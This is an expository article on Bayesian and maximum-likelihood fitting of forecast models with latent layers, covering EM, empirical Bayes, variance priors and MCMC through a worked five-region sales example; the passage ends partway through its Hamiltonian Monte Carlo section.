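# Bayesian and maximum-likelihood fitting of forecast models with latent layers, and when to pay for expert priors

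## What a forecast model with latent layers is

A statistical forecast model uses probability distributions to link past data to a quantity not yet observed. Many models also contain quantities that are never observed, such as the underlying demand behind a shop's erratic weekly sales, or the state of the economy behind a quarterly growth figure. A *latent layer* is a set of unobserved quantities that stands between a model's parameters and its data. *Hyperparameters* are the parameters that govern the layer's distribution, such as its mean or spread.

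Forecasters fit these models in two main ways. Maximum likelihood picks the single set of hyperparameter values that makes the observed data most probable, often using the EM algorithm. A full Bayesian fit computes a joint probability distribution for all the unknowns, and it needs a *prior*, a distribution that describes which hyperparameter values were plausible before the data arrived. A forecaster can write down a broad prior with little effort, or ask experts for a sharper one, which takes their time and usually money. Whether the sharper prior is worth this depends largely on how tightly the data alone constrain the hyperparameters, and in models with latent layers they often constrain them only loosely.

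### Kinds of latent layer

Group effects arise wherever data come from related units, such as the shops of a chain or several trials of one drug. Each unit has its own true value, which varies around a common mean and is observed only with noise. Chapados (2014), in *Effective Bayesian Modeling of Groups of Related Count Time Series*, built such a model for goods that sell rarely, such as aircraft spare parts, where one item's record may hold only 30 to 100 weekly or monthly counts, many of them zero. Each item has its own long-run level of demand, drawn from a distribution shared by the whole group. In a further latent layer, the item's expected demand drifts from period to period around that level.

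That drift is an example of a hidden trend. The simplest version, which Kitagawa (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Estimation for State-Space Models Using the Non-Gaussian Filter*, uses as a test case, has two equations:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + vₜ  and  yₜ = xₜ + wₜ

The trend x takes a random step v in each period, and the observation y is the trend plus noise w. The spreads of v and w are the hyperparameters. Economists apply the same equations to inflation, with x as the lasting part of price growth and w as the temporary part. *State Space Model Programming in Turing.jl* (2025) works through an example.

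A hidden regime changes abruptly, unlike a trend, which changes gradually. In the model that the economist James Hamilton introduced in 1989, the economy is in either recession or expansion, each with its own average growth rate, and it switches between them with fixed probabilities. Qin and Qu (2026), in *Regime-Switching Models for Disaggregated Data*, fitted a model of this type to total US GDP growth from 1972 to 2019, and the estimated recession probabilities showed almost no sign of the recession of the early 2000s. They then fitted the same form of model, with the same prior, to 30 components of GDP and recovered every official recession, because the components carried more information about the same regime than their sum did.

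In test data, the latent quantities are the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, sets the chance of a correct answer to σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The chance is 50 per cent when the two are equal and 73 per cent when ability is one unit higher. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) applies this formula to language models that solve planning problems. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) add a slope for each benchmark and use 1,324 scores to place 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They then forecast the capability of the leading models, which no single benchmark measures, by extrapolating its trend.

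### Five regions and a sixth

An invented firm sells in five regions. Its estimates of sales growth over the past year are y = 12, 4, 9, −3 and 8 per cent, each with a standard error of s = 4 points. Write θⱼ for the true growth in region j. The model has two levels:

yⱼ | θⱼ ~ N(θⱼ, s²)  and  θⱼ | μ, τ ~ N(μ, τ²)

where N(a, b) is a normal distribution with mean a and variance b. The five θⱼ form the latent layer. The hyperparameters are μ, the common mean, and τ, the *between-group spread*: the standard deviation of the true group values around their common mean. Medical researchers pool clinical trials with exactly this model, under the name normal-normal hierarchical model, and Röver (2017), in *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package*, sets out its formulas in full.

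The firm is about to enter a sixth region, and the task is to forecast θ₆, the true growth there. A forecast of the reported figure y₆ would have the same centre, but its variance would be larger by s² = 16.

### Averaging over the latent layer

For given hyperparameters, the joint density of the data and the latent layer is a product over regions:

p(y, θ | μ, τ) = ∏ⱼ N(yⱼ | θⱼ, s²) × N(θⱼ | μ, τ²)

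It may seem natural to maximise this expression over everything unknown at once, θ included. That fails. Set every θⱼ equal to μ and let τ shrink towards zero: the second factor grows without limit, whatever the data. The hyperparameters need a criterion from which the θⱼ have gone, and averaging over them supplies one. The result is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the data given the hyperparameters alone:

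L(μ, τ) = ∏ⱼ ∫ N(yⱼ | θⱼ, s²) N(θⱼ | μ, τ²) dθⱼ = ∏ⱼ N(yⱼ | μ, s² + τ²)

Each reported figure varies around μ because of sampling error and real regional differences, and the two variances add. Because the standard errors are equal, the maximum-likelihood estimates can be calculated by hand. The estimate of μ is the plain average, 6. The squared deviations from it sum to 134, so the estimated total variance is 134/5 = 26.8. Subtracting the sampling variance of 16 leaves τ² = 10.8, or τ ≈ 3.3.

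The likelihood is fairly flat around its peak, however. With μ held at 6, it is still 67 per cent of its maximum when τ is zero (no real regional differences) and 64 per cent when τ is 6. Five noisy figures barely distinguish a firm whose regions are all alike from one whose regions differ widely, and the forecast for a sixth region depends heavily on which is true.

The integral was easy because a normal density times a normal density gives another, and because the five regions separate into five one-dimensional problems. Losing either feature makes the calculation harder. A logistic curve for right and wrong answers, combined with a normal distribution of ability, has no closed-form integral. In a time series the latent values are linked, so the integral no longer splits. Qin and Qu's GDP sample covers 190 quarters, and with two possible regimes in each, there are 2¹⁹⁰, or about 10⁵⁷, histories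 to sum over. The sum is still manageable because the next regime depends only on the current one, so a program can move through the quarters in order and carry forward just two probabilities.

Kitagawa does the same for a continuous trend. The method divides the range of the trend into a grid and assigns each cell a probability. For each new observation, it spreads these probabilities out to allow for the random step, reweights them by how well each cell fits the observation, and records the density of that observation given the earlier ones. The logarithms of these densities add up to the log marginal likelihood. With 100 grid points, one step takes about 10,000 multiplications. A latent state with four components, at 100 grid points each, needs 100 million points, and Kitagawa considers about four components the practical limit on a desktop computer. Random simulation can handle more components,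 but it adds noise to the likelihood. In Kitagawa's trend example, even with a million simulated values per period, the likelihood curve was too jagged for standard optimisers to maximise reliably.

### Two forecasts from one model

Maximum likelihood estimates the hyperparameters by

(μ̂, τ̂) = the values that maximise L(μ, τ)

and the *plug-in forecast* then treats these estimates as if they were the truth: p(θ₆ | μ̂, τ̂) = N(μ̂, τ̂²). For the sixth region that is a normal distribution with mean 6 and variance 10.8, and a 95 per cent interval from about −0.4 to 12.4.

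The Bayesian route starts from a prior p(μ, τ) and applies Bayes' rule to get the *posterior*, the distribution of the hyperparameters once the data are in:

p(μ, τ | y) = L(μ, τ) p(μ, τ) / ∫∫ L(μ, τ) p(μ, τ) dμ dτ

The *posterior predictive forecast* averages the forecasts for all hyperparameter values, weighted by their posterior probability:

p(θ₆ | y) = ∫∫ N(θ₆ | μ, τ²) p(μ, τ | y) dμ dτ

(Terms differ between authors. Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, reserve "marginal likelihood" for the denominator of Bayes' rule, which averages over the hyperparameters too.)

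The plug-in and posterior predictive forecasts both allow for chance differences between regions, but only the posterior predictive forecast also allows for uncertainty about μ and τ. *Posterior Predictive Sampling*, a chapter in the guide to the Bayesian modelling program Stan, calls the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty can be large. If τ is fixed at 3.3 and μ has a flat prior, Röver's formula for a new group adds (s² + τ²)/5 = 5.4 to the forecast variance, raising it from 10.8 to 16.2 before any allowance for uncertainty about τ. The difference between the two forecasts shrinks as data accumulate. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) gives the simplest case, normal data with variance 1 and an unknown mean. The plug-in variance stays at 1, while the posterior predictive variance is 1.2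 after five observations and 1.01 after a hundred.

The two forecasts share a centre in the regional example, but they generally do not in models for probabilities, as Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026) explain for medical risk scores in *Progression to the mean*. If a patient's log-odds of an event have a posterior mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the plug-in risk is 88 per cent, but the average risk over the posterior is about 84 per cent. The curve that converts log-odds to risk flattens near its top, so log-odds below the mean lower the risk more than log-odds equally far above the mean raise it.

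### Empirical Bayes, and what EM is

Suppose the firm also wants better estimates for the regions it already has. With the hyperparameters fixed at their maximum-likelihood values, Bayes' rule gives each θⱼ a distribution whose mean is a weighted average of yⱼ and the common mean. The weight on yⱼ is τ²/(τ² + s²) = 10.8/26.8, or 40 per cent. The estimate for the fourth region rises from −3 to 2.4, and the estimate for the first falls from 12 to 8.4.

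This is *empirical Bayes*, which estimates the hyperparameters from the data, then infers the latent layer by Bayes' rule as though the hyperparameters had been known. It is intermediate between the other two fits because it gives a single value for each hyperparameter and a distribution for each latent quantity. As Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) write in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, full Bayes averages p(θⱼ | yⱼ, μ, τ) over the posterior of the hyperparameters, while empirical Bayes evaluates it at a single estimate of them.

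Their paper openly attacks empirical Bayes. Its main objection, which goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley, is that the method uses the same data twice, once to choose the distribution of the θⱼ and once to update it, and so reports too little uncertainty. They accept a milder reading from I. J. Good, who treated the method as an approximation to the full Bayesian fit. The approximation is good when the marginal likelihood has a sharp peak, typically with many groups, and can be poor with few. Rizzelli, Rousseau and Petrone (2024), in *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning*, defend much the same view by proving that in regular models the empirical Bayes and full Bayesian posteriors converge as data accumulate, though they can differ a good deal at a given sample size. On either account, the approximation is doubtful with five regions.

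EM is an algorithm that can be used with or without a prior, so practitioners who frame their choice as "EM versus Bayes", as they often do, are confusing the algorithm with the decision to use a prior. EM alternates between inferring the latent layer and re-estimating the parameters until it settles on a maximum, either of the likelihood or of the likelihood multiplied by a prior. *Combined shrinkage of fixed and random effects in linear mixed models* (2026) derives an estimate of the second kind for a model with group effects, which adds a term from the prior to the usual EM update for maximum likelihood. The term vanishes when the prior is uninformative. The result is a posterior mode, the most probable value under the posterior. Ho and colleagues do something similar without the Bayesian vocabulary. They fit capabilities and difficulties by least squares with a penalty on large values,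 which is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero if the errors are normal.

The main distinction is between a point estimate and a distribution. Röver reports both for six trials of a drug given to children after liver transplants. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the between-trial spread τ was 0.33. The joint posterior for μ and τ peaked at τ = 0.09, while the posterior for τ alone peaked at 0.25, so the posterior mode depended on whether μ had been averaged out first. The 95 per cent interval for τ ran from 0 to 0.86, and a forecast built on any one of the point values leaves out most of that range. With a flat prior, the posterior mode coincides with the maximum-likelihood estimate, but a forecast that averages over the posterior still differs from one that uses only its peak.

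### Scoring the forecasts

Three measures can be used to compare forecasts once outcomes are known. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that was confident and wrong scores very low.

The *Brier score* for forecasts of yes-or-no events is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. Lower is better, and an 80 per cent forecast of an event that occurs scores 0.04. Sadatsafavi and Riley point out that the posterior mean of a probability minimises expected loss under both squared-error and information-based measures if the model and prior are sound.

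*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside forecast intervals of a stated probability. About 90 per cent of outcomes should fall inside 90 per cent intervals. Very wide intervals can reach any coverage target, so coverage means little unless the interval width is also reported.

Rizzelli and colleagues note that, for data that arrive in sequence, the log scores of the one-step-ahead forecasts add up to the log marginal likelihood. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the hyperparameters with the best total log score on the sample. Because the selection uses the whole sample, this total tends to overstate accuracy on new data, so a fair comparison of two fits needs a *held-out score*, computed on data that neither fit used.

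## Fitting by maximum likelihood with the EM algorithm

The hand calculation for the five regions worked only because every region had the same standard error. If the standard errors differ, the equations for the maximum of L(μ, τ) have no closed-form solution, and a program has to search for it. The EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm is one way to do this. If we could observe the latent layer, the true growth rates θⱼ, we could estimate μ by their average and τ² by their average squared deviation from it. Because we can't, EM alternates between inferring the θⱼ and re-estimating μ and τ.

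Statisticians had found the EM algorithm separately for several kinds of problem before Dempster, Laird and Rubin named it and gave it a general theory in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm* (1977).

### The two steps

Write φ for the hyperparameters, here μ and τ, and φ₀ for their current values. One iteration consists of

E-step: Q(φ | φ₀) = E[log p(y, θ | φ)], with θ distributed as p(θ | y, φ₀)

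M-step: φ₁ = the value of φ that maximises Q(φ | φ₀)

The E-step takes the log density that one would maximise if θ were known and averages it over the current distribution of θ. In many models this log density depends on θ only through a few sums, such as Σθⱼ and Σθⱼ², so the E-step only needs their expected values. To find a posterior mode instead, the M-step maximises Q plus the log of the prior.

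No iteration can lower the likelihood. To see why, start from an identity that holds for every θ:

log L(φ) = log p(y, θ | φ) − log p(θ | y, φ)

Now average both sides over p(θ | y, φ₀). The left side does not contain θ and stays the same, and the first term on the right becomes Q. Taking the difference between φ₁ and φ₀ gives

log L(φ₁) − log L(φ₀) = [Q(φ₁ | φ₀) − Q(φ₀ | φ₀)] + E[log p(θ | y, φ₀) − log p(θ | y, φ₁)]

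The bracket with the Qs cannot be negative, because φ₁ maximises Q. The final expectation is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. The log-likelihood therefore rises by at least as much as Q does. This holds even if the M-step only increases Q without maximising it, which helps when a full maximisation is difficult. Programmers can also use the result to check their code, because a likelihood that falls from one iteration to the next means that the update equations contain an error (Holmes, 2013, *Derivation of an EM algorithm for constrained and unconstrained multivariate autoregressive state-space*).

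### The five regions, iteration by iteration

In the regional model, the E-step is the empirical Bayes calculation of the previous section. Given the current μ and τ, region j's true growth has a normal distribution with

mean mⱼ = μ + B(yⱼ − μ) and variance V = 16B, where B = τ²/(τ² + 16)

The M-step sets μ to the average of the mⱼ, and τ² to the average of (mⱼ − μ)² plus V. If μ starts at 6, the average of the data, it stays there. The reported figures have an average squared deviation of 26.8, so the update for the spread is

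τ² new = 26.8B² + 16B

Start from τ² = 16, which makes B one half. The five means are then 9, 5, 7.5, 1.5 and 7, with an average squared deviation of 6.7. Adding V = 8 gives a new τ² of 14.7. Further iterations approach the maximum-likelihood value of 10.8, or τ ≈ 3.3:

| Iteration | τ² | Change in τ² | Log-likelihood below its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | – | 0.037 |
| 1 | 14.7 | −1.3 | 0.022 |
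| 2 | 13.8 | −0.9 | 0.014 |
| 7 | 11.8 | −0.23 | 0.0017 |
| 10 | 11.4 | −0.12 | 0.0005 |
| 33 | 10.8 | −0.002 | below 0.0001 |

The update for τ² includes V because the estimates mⱼ vary less than the true values θⱼ, and V makes up the difference. If we drop V and treat each mⱼ as the observed value of θⱼ, the update becomes 26.8B², and τ² falls from 16 to 6.7, 2.3 and 0.4 on its way to zero. Maximising the joint density over all the unknowns at once causes the same collapse.

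### Convergence and missing information

Close to the maximum, each iteration multiplies the remaining error by a nearly constant factor, which is the slope of the update. B changes with τ² at the rate (1 − B)²/16, so the slope is

(53.6B + 16)(1 − B)²/16

At the maximum, 1 − B equals 16/26.8. Replacing 26.8 with 16/(1 − B) simplifies the slope to (1 + B)(1 − B) = 1 − B². With B = 0.40 the slope is 0.84, so each iteration removes only about 16 per cent of the remaining error.

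The convergence factor is the fraction of information lost because the latent layer is hidden. Information here means the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak; the sharper the peak, the more precisely the data determine the parameter. If the five θⱼ were visible, the information about τ² would be 5/(2τ⁴). The noisy figures supply 5/(2(τ² + 16)²), which is a fraction B² of that, or 16 per cent, so 84 per cent is lost. Dempster and colleagues show that the factor equals the fraction lost in general, and that with several parameters, the combination that loses the largest fraction determines how fast EM converges. In their opening example, a genetic model for 197 animals, the factor is 0.13, and eight iterations brought the estimate to within 0.00000002 of the answer.

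The factor does not depend on the number of regions, so EM would converge no faster with fifty regions than with five if the spread and standard errors were the same. Halving the standard errors would cut the factor to 0.47. The factor for the common mean μ is 1 − B = 0.60, so μ converges before τ. An informative prior on τ would usually speed up the search for a posterior mode, because it supplies some of the missing information.

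### The E-step in other models

The E-step computes the mean and variance of each hidden trend value xₜ given the whole series of observations yₜ, and the covariance of each neighbouring pair of trend values. The Kalman smoother does this in two passes. The forward pass predicts xₜ with variance P, then moves the prediction towards yₜ by a fraction P/(P + r) of the gap, where r is the variance of the noise. The backward pass revises each estimate using later data. If the final estimate for period t + 1 is higher than the forward pass predicted, the estimate for period t rises by part of the difference. The M-step then sets the variance of the trend's random step to the average expected value of (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)², and the variance of the noise to the average expected value of (yₜ − xₜ)².

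In *An Approach to Time Series Smoothing and Forecasting Using the EM Algorithm* (1982), Shumway and Stoffer developed this combination for series with missing observations and used it to forecast an economic series. The method assumes that the hyperparameters stay constant over time. If they could change freely every period, each value would have to be estimated from a single observation, as *Deep Learning-based Approaches for State Space Models* (2024) points out. Holmes warns that a wrong assumption about the initial state can ruin the estimates without any visible sign, and suggests estimating that state as another parameter.

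*EM versus Markov chain Monte Carlo for Estimation of Hidden Markov Models* (Rydén, 2008) describes the forward-backward recursion, which is the E-step for hidden regimes. The forward pass, which also computes the likelihood, gives the joint probability of each regime and the data so far. The backward pass gives the probability of all later data given each regime. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the probability of recession in each quarter given the whole sample, and a similar product gives the joint probability of the regimes in each pair of neighbouring quarters. In the M-step, the probability of moving from expansion to recession becomes the expected number of such moves divided by the expected number of quarters in expansion, excluding the last quarter of the sample. Each regime's average growth becomes the average of growth over all quarters, weighted by the probability of that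 regime in each quarter. Without rescaling along the way, the numbers in both passes shrink or grow exponentially and soon fall outside the range a computer can represent.

The E-step has no exact solution when a model combines a logistic curve with normally distributed ability. If each test-taker has one latent quantity, a program can approximate the E-step with a grid of ability values, weighting each value by how well it explains that person's answers. It then fits each item's difficulty to the weighted values. The same method works when the test-takers are AI systems and the items are tasks.

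When many latent quantities are linked, a grid becomes too large, but simulation can replace it. Monte Carlo EM averages the log density over random draws of the latent layer. *On Convergence Properties of the Monte Carlo EM Algorithm* (Neath, 2012) covers its convergence. Because the draws are random, the likelihood can fall from one iteration to the next, so a fall no longer proves a program error. In the regional example, 100 draws per iteration would give each new τ² a random error of about 0.6 near the maximum, which is as large as the distance left after ten exact iterations. A common remedy is to use few draws at first and many more towards the end.

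### Standard errors

EM gives a point estimate but no measure of its precision, because it never computes the curvature of the log-likelihood. The usual way to get one is to calculate the second derivatives of the log marginal likelihood at the maximum, reverse their sign to get the *observed information*, and invert the result to get variances. For the regions, this gives a standard error of 2.3 for μ. The information for τ² is 5/(2 × 26.8²) = 0.0035, so its estimate of 10.8 has a variance of 287 and a standard error of 17.

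The convergence factor gives the same variance. In the discussion printed with Dempster and colleagues' paper, the geneticist Cedric Smith noted that an estimate's variance equals its complete-data variance divided by one minus the factor. If the θⱼ were observed, the variance of τ² would be 2 × 10.8²/5 = 46.7, and dividing this by 0.162 again gives 287. For models with a single slow parameter, this is a useful check on a numerical second derivative.

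A standard error larger than its estimate is a sign that the normal approximation has failed. Here the approximation gives a 95 per cent interval for τ² from −22 to 44, but a variance cannot be negative. A more sensible interval comes directly from the likelihood, using the usual large-sample rule of keeping every value of τ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. This gives a range for τ from 0 to 10.5.

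The *parametric bootstrap* uses simulation instead of the normal approximation. It generates many artificial data sets from the fitted model, refits the model to each, and measures uncertainty by the spread of the new estimates. For the five regions, the middle 95 per cent of refitted values of τ runs from 0 to 6.6, and about 44 per cent of refitted values are exactly zero. The upper limit is too low, because every artificial data set is generated with the fitted τ of 3.3 and maximum likelihood tends to underestimate the spread when there are few groups. *Important notes about the algorithms*, from the guide to the MARSS R package for state-space models, describes how to estimate such bias by bootstrap and remove it. The corrected estimate is more variable.

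Regime models need an extra step because the labels "regime 1" and "regime 2" are arbitrary and may swap between refits. Rydén sorts the regimes by their means before computing intervals. The bootstrap also multiplies computing time by the number of refits, whereas observed information takes almost no extra time to compute once the model is fitted.

### Local maxima

EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can still converge to the wrong peak. Wu (1983) proved in *On the Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm* that, under conditions many practical models meet, EM approaches points where the slope of the likelihood is zero, which may be lower peaks or saddles. The proof guarantees the maximum-likelihood estimate only if the likelihood has a single peak and is smooth enough. The likelihood of the regional model with equal standard errors has one peak, but models with regimes or several latent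 components often have more.

In the 1977 discussion, Gordon Murray reported fitting multivariate normal distributions to simulated data with missing values, running EM from two starting points on each data set. In some settings, about 5 per cent of the data sets gave two different answers. The true share with more than one peak was at least that high, because two starting points can miss other peaks. He had begun the study after a real data set with eight variables gave two solutions that differed only in one variance, by a factor of 30.

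The remedy is to run EM from many random starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. Rydén used 50 for each regime model he fitted to daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, and warns that using only 10 carries a considerable risk of missing the highest peak. He also notes that a four-regime model includes every three-regime model as a special case, so its maximum likelihood cannot be lower. If the fitted value is lower, the search has missed the highest peak. One should again sort the regimes before comparing runs, because two solutions that differ only in their labels are the same solution.

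### Slow progress that looks like convergence

Most programs stop when an iteration changes the estimates or the log-likelihood by less than some tolerance. If the convergence factor is c, the error remaining after a step is c/(1 − c) times the size of that step. This multiple is about 5 for the regions, but 49 when c = 0.98. Rolf Sundberg said in the 1977 discussion that he had found factors above 0.98 in mixture models and judged EM impractical for them.

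In the regional example, a program that stops once an iteration raises the log-likelihood by less than 0.001 would stop at iteration 7, with τ² at 11.8 instead of 10.8. That error is negligible compared with a standard error of 17, but stopping early can matter when the factor is near 1 and the likelihood is sharper.

A plot of the log-likelihood and each parameter against the iteration number shows whether the curves have flattened. The ratio of successive changes gives an estimate of c, which can be used to estimate the remaining error. Iterations 8, 9 and 10 give a ratio of 0.81. Adding all the future changes implied by this ratio to the current estimate gives a limit of 10.85, close to the true 10.8. Another check is to tighten the tolerance a hundredfold and see whether the estimates change.

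EM is slowest when the likelihood peaks at zero spread. Suppose the five figures had an average squared deviation of 12, less than sampling error alone would produce. The maximum-likelihood estimate of τ is then zero, but B shrinks along with τ, so the factor 1 − B² approaches 1 and EM keeps slowing down and never reaches zero. Starting from τ = 4, the estimate is 1.8 after 10 iterations, 0.7 after 100 and still 0.25 after 1,000. A program that stops when τ² changes by less than 0.001 would report τ ≈ 0.5 after a little over 200 iterations, and a reader could take that for a real difference between regions. Stephen Fienberg warned in 1977 that in factor analysis EM may stop long before anyone can recognise a variance as zero.

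One can check for this by computing the likelihood directly at τ = 0 and comparing it with the reported maximum. Zero is a bad starting value for EM, though, because B is then zero and every update leaves τ at zero, whatever the data.

### Finishing with a faster method

Newton's method uses the curvature of the log-likelihood as well as its slope, and close to a peak it converges much faster than EM. Starting from τ² = 16, it goes to 8.3, 10.4, 10.79 and 10.80, so it gets as far in four steps as EM does in more than thirty iterations. Quasi-Newton methods such as BFGS estimate the curvature from successive slopes. These slopes are easy to compute because the slope of Q at the current values equals the slope of the log-likelihood there. A version that accepts bounds can also reach an estimate of exactly zero.

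These methods lack EM's guarantee. In the regional example, the log-likelihood curves upward for any τ² above 37.6, so Newton's method moves away from the peak there. Starting from τ² = 50, Newton's first step goes to 259, while EM's goes to 27.5.

It therefore makes sense to start with EM and finish with a quasi-Newton method such as BFGS, which can be sensitive to where it starts. MARSS's *Notes* give code that runs ten EM iterations and passes the result to BFGS. They add that BFGS is much faster than EM for some models and much slower for others, so timing both on the model at hand is worthwhile.

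## Fitting the full posterior distribution by simulation

EM, BFGS and Newton's method each give a single pair of values for μ and τ. A full Bayesian fit describes every pair that is plausible given the data, which in most models requires simulation. The regional model is small enough for ordinary numerical integration as well, which gives exact answers that a simulation should reproduce.

### The posterior for the five regions

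Flat priors treat every value of μ, and every positive value of τ, as equally plausible beforehand. The joint posterior is then proportional to the marginal likelihood, and averaging over μ leaves

p(τ | y) ∝ (τ² + 16)⁻² exp(−67/(τ² + 16))

where 67 is half the sum of squared deviations from the mean. To get probabilities, compute this curve at τ = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and add up the areas of the strips in between. The area from 0 to 10 is 0.00086 and the area beyond 10 is 0.00020, so about 19 per cent of the posterior lies above 10. Half of the total area lies below 5.5, the posterior median, whereas the maximum-likelihood estimate was 3.3. The central 95 per cent of the posterior runs from 0.4 to 22.

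Part of the difference from maximum likelihood comes from μ. Maximum likelihood divides the sum of squares, 134, by five, as though 6 were known to be the true mean. Averaging over μ has the same effect as dividing by four, which puts the peak of the curve at τ² = 134/4 − 16 = 17.5, or τ = 4.2. The rest comes from the shape of the curve, which stops at zero on the left but has a long tail on the right because five figures are too few to rule out a large spread.

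Each simulated forecast for the sixth region takes three draws: τ from the posterior above, μ from N(6, (τ² + 16)/5), and θ₆ from N(μ, τ²). Repeating this a few thousand times gives a sample from the posterior predictive forecast. Martin and colleagues also describe averaging the densities N(μ, τ²) over the draws of μ and τ instead of drawing θ₆.

The resulting 95 per cent interval runs from about −14 to 26, three times as wide as the plug-in interval of −0.4 to 12.4. The posterior predictive forecast gives a 17 per cent probability that true growth in the new region is negative, compared with 3 per cent under the plug-in forecast.

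### Default priors for the spread

Some of that width comes from the flat prior on τ, which gives a spread between 90 and 100 points as much weight as one between 0 and 10. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, recommended starting with a flat prior but expected trouble with few groups. With one or two groups the posterior has infinite area, and with four or five its right tail may still be too heavy. He tested the prior on a study of coaching in eight schools for the SAT, a US college admission test. It worked well with all eight schools, but with only three, the posterior included implausibly large spreads.

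A *weakly informative prior* is a broad prior that rules out only implausible values and needs no expert. For a spread, the usual choices are the half-normal and the half-Cauchy, which are the positive halves of distributions centred on zero. Both have a scale A, which the forecaster sets somewhat above the largest spread that seems likely. They differ in their tails: the half-Cauchy gives a 6 per cent probability to values above 10A, and the half-normal gives practically none. In the regional example, with a scale of 10 points and a flat prior on μ throughout, numerical integration gives:

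| Prior | Posterior median of τ | Probability that τ exceeds 10 | 95% interval for θ₆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on τ | 5.5 | 19% | −14 to 26 |
| Half-normal, scale 10 | 4.6 | 9% | −9 to 21 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 10 | 4.4 | 9% | −9 to 21 |
| Inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) on τ² | 1.2 | 3% | −4 to 16 |

The inverse-gamma prior was popular because it makes Gibbs sampling easy, and users chose tiny settings such as 0.001, believing these made it uninformative. But when the spread τ is above about 0.1, its prior density is nearly proportional to 1/τ, so τ is about as likely a priori to fall between 0.1 and 1 as between 1 and 10. The data cannot correct this, because the likelihood is nearly flat close to zero. For the regions, the posterior probability that τ is below 1 is 46 per cent, compared with 6 per cent under the flat prior. Changing the setting from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the 46 per cent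 to 54 per cent, so the answer depends heavily on an arbitrary setting.

The inverse-gamma density is zero at τ = 0, which excludes groups that are exactly alike. *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (2011) treats this as a compelling reason to replace the inverse-gamma prior with the half-Cauchy. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) still defends inverse-gamma priors whose settings come from a plausible range for the spread, but recommends comparing the results with those from a half-t prior.

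The half-t family includes the half-Cauchy and approaches the half-normal as its tails get lighter. Guidance has moved towards lighter tails. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) reports that Gelman, who suggested the half-Cauchy in 2006, later advised a half-t with a modest scale. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) uses half-normal priors because its designs have at least 100 sites, enough to estimate τ well, and the lighter tails make sampling more stable. A tighter prior is also useful when there are few groups, because the data then provide little information about τ. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) notes this problem in trials with a handful of patient subgroups, and suggests basing the half-normal's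 scale on the treatment effect assumed when the trial was planned.

Published default priors assume particular units. Stan's documentation has recommended a half-normal with scale 1, but a user reported estimated spreads above 10 in the Stan forum thread *Prior recommendation for scale parameters in hierarchical models too strong?*. The reply was that the default assumes parameters on roughly a unit scale. The spread between regions is measured in percentage points, so this default would put 95 per cent of the prior probability below 2 points.

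A half-normal or half-Cauchy prior with a scale suited to the units is a sensible default for five groups. Gelman treats any such prior as provisional. If the posterior puts substantial probability on values that make no sense, the forecaster knows something that the prior left out and should add it before considering an elicited prior.

### One Gibbs sweep

Numerical integration stops being practical when many unknowns are linked. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) instead takes a random path through the possible values, following rules that make it visit each area in proportion to its posterior probability. Each draw depends on the one before, so early draws still reflect the starting point, and programs discard them as warm-up.

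Gibbs sampling, the simplest version for many hierarchical models, updates one block of unknowns at a time, drawing it from its distribution given all the others. In the regional model with flat priors, one sweep is

θⱼ ~ N(mⱼ, V), with mⱼ and V from the E-step

μ ~ N(average of the θⱼ, τ²/5)

τ² = Σ(θⱼ − μ)²/X, with X from a chi-squared distribution with 4 degrees of freedom

The Gibbs sampler starts from μ = 6 and τ = 4, as in the EM example. A random draw of the θⱼ might give 10.4, 2.2, 8.1, 0.7 and 10.1. Their average is 6.3, so μ is drawn from N(6.3, 3.2), which might give 5.6. The squared distances of the θⱼ from 5.6 add up to 85. If X is 3.0, the new τ² is 28.4 and τ is 5.3, and the next sweep starts from these values of μ and τ. EM uses the same distribution of the θⱼ but averages over it, so it settles on one value of τ, while the Gibbs sampler keeps drawing new ones.

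The sampler can move slowly, for much the same reason that EM does. When the regional figures are noisy, the θⱼ depend mostly on the current μ and τ, and the next τ depends on those θⱼ. *Sampling the Funnel* (Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida, 2026), a survey of samplers for hierarchical models, estimates that crossing the posterior of τ takes around 1/B² sweeps or one sweep per group, whichever is fewer. That is about five sweeps for the five regions, but would be about 100 for 200 regions with B = 0.1.

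### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) updates all the unknowns at once, using the slope of the posterior to guide each move. It works like a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is the negative log of the posterior density, so the most probable values lie in the valleys. The sampler starts the ball at the current values, pushes it with random strength in a random direction, follows its path for a while, and takes the end point as a candidate for the next draw.

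Write q for the unknowns and r for the ball's momentum, with one component per unknown. The total energy is

H(q, r) = −log p(q | y) + ½ Σ rᵢ²

The computer follows the path in short steps, repeatedly updating the momentum from the slope and then the position from the momentum. With exact motion, H would stay constant and every candidate would be accepted. Finite steps change H slightly, by ΔH, so the sampler accepts the candidate with probability min(1, e^(−ΔH)) and otherwise stays where it was. This correction gives the chain the right long-run distribution for any step size. A fresh random push then starts the next path.

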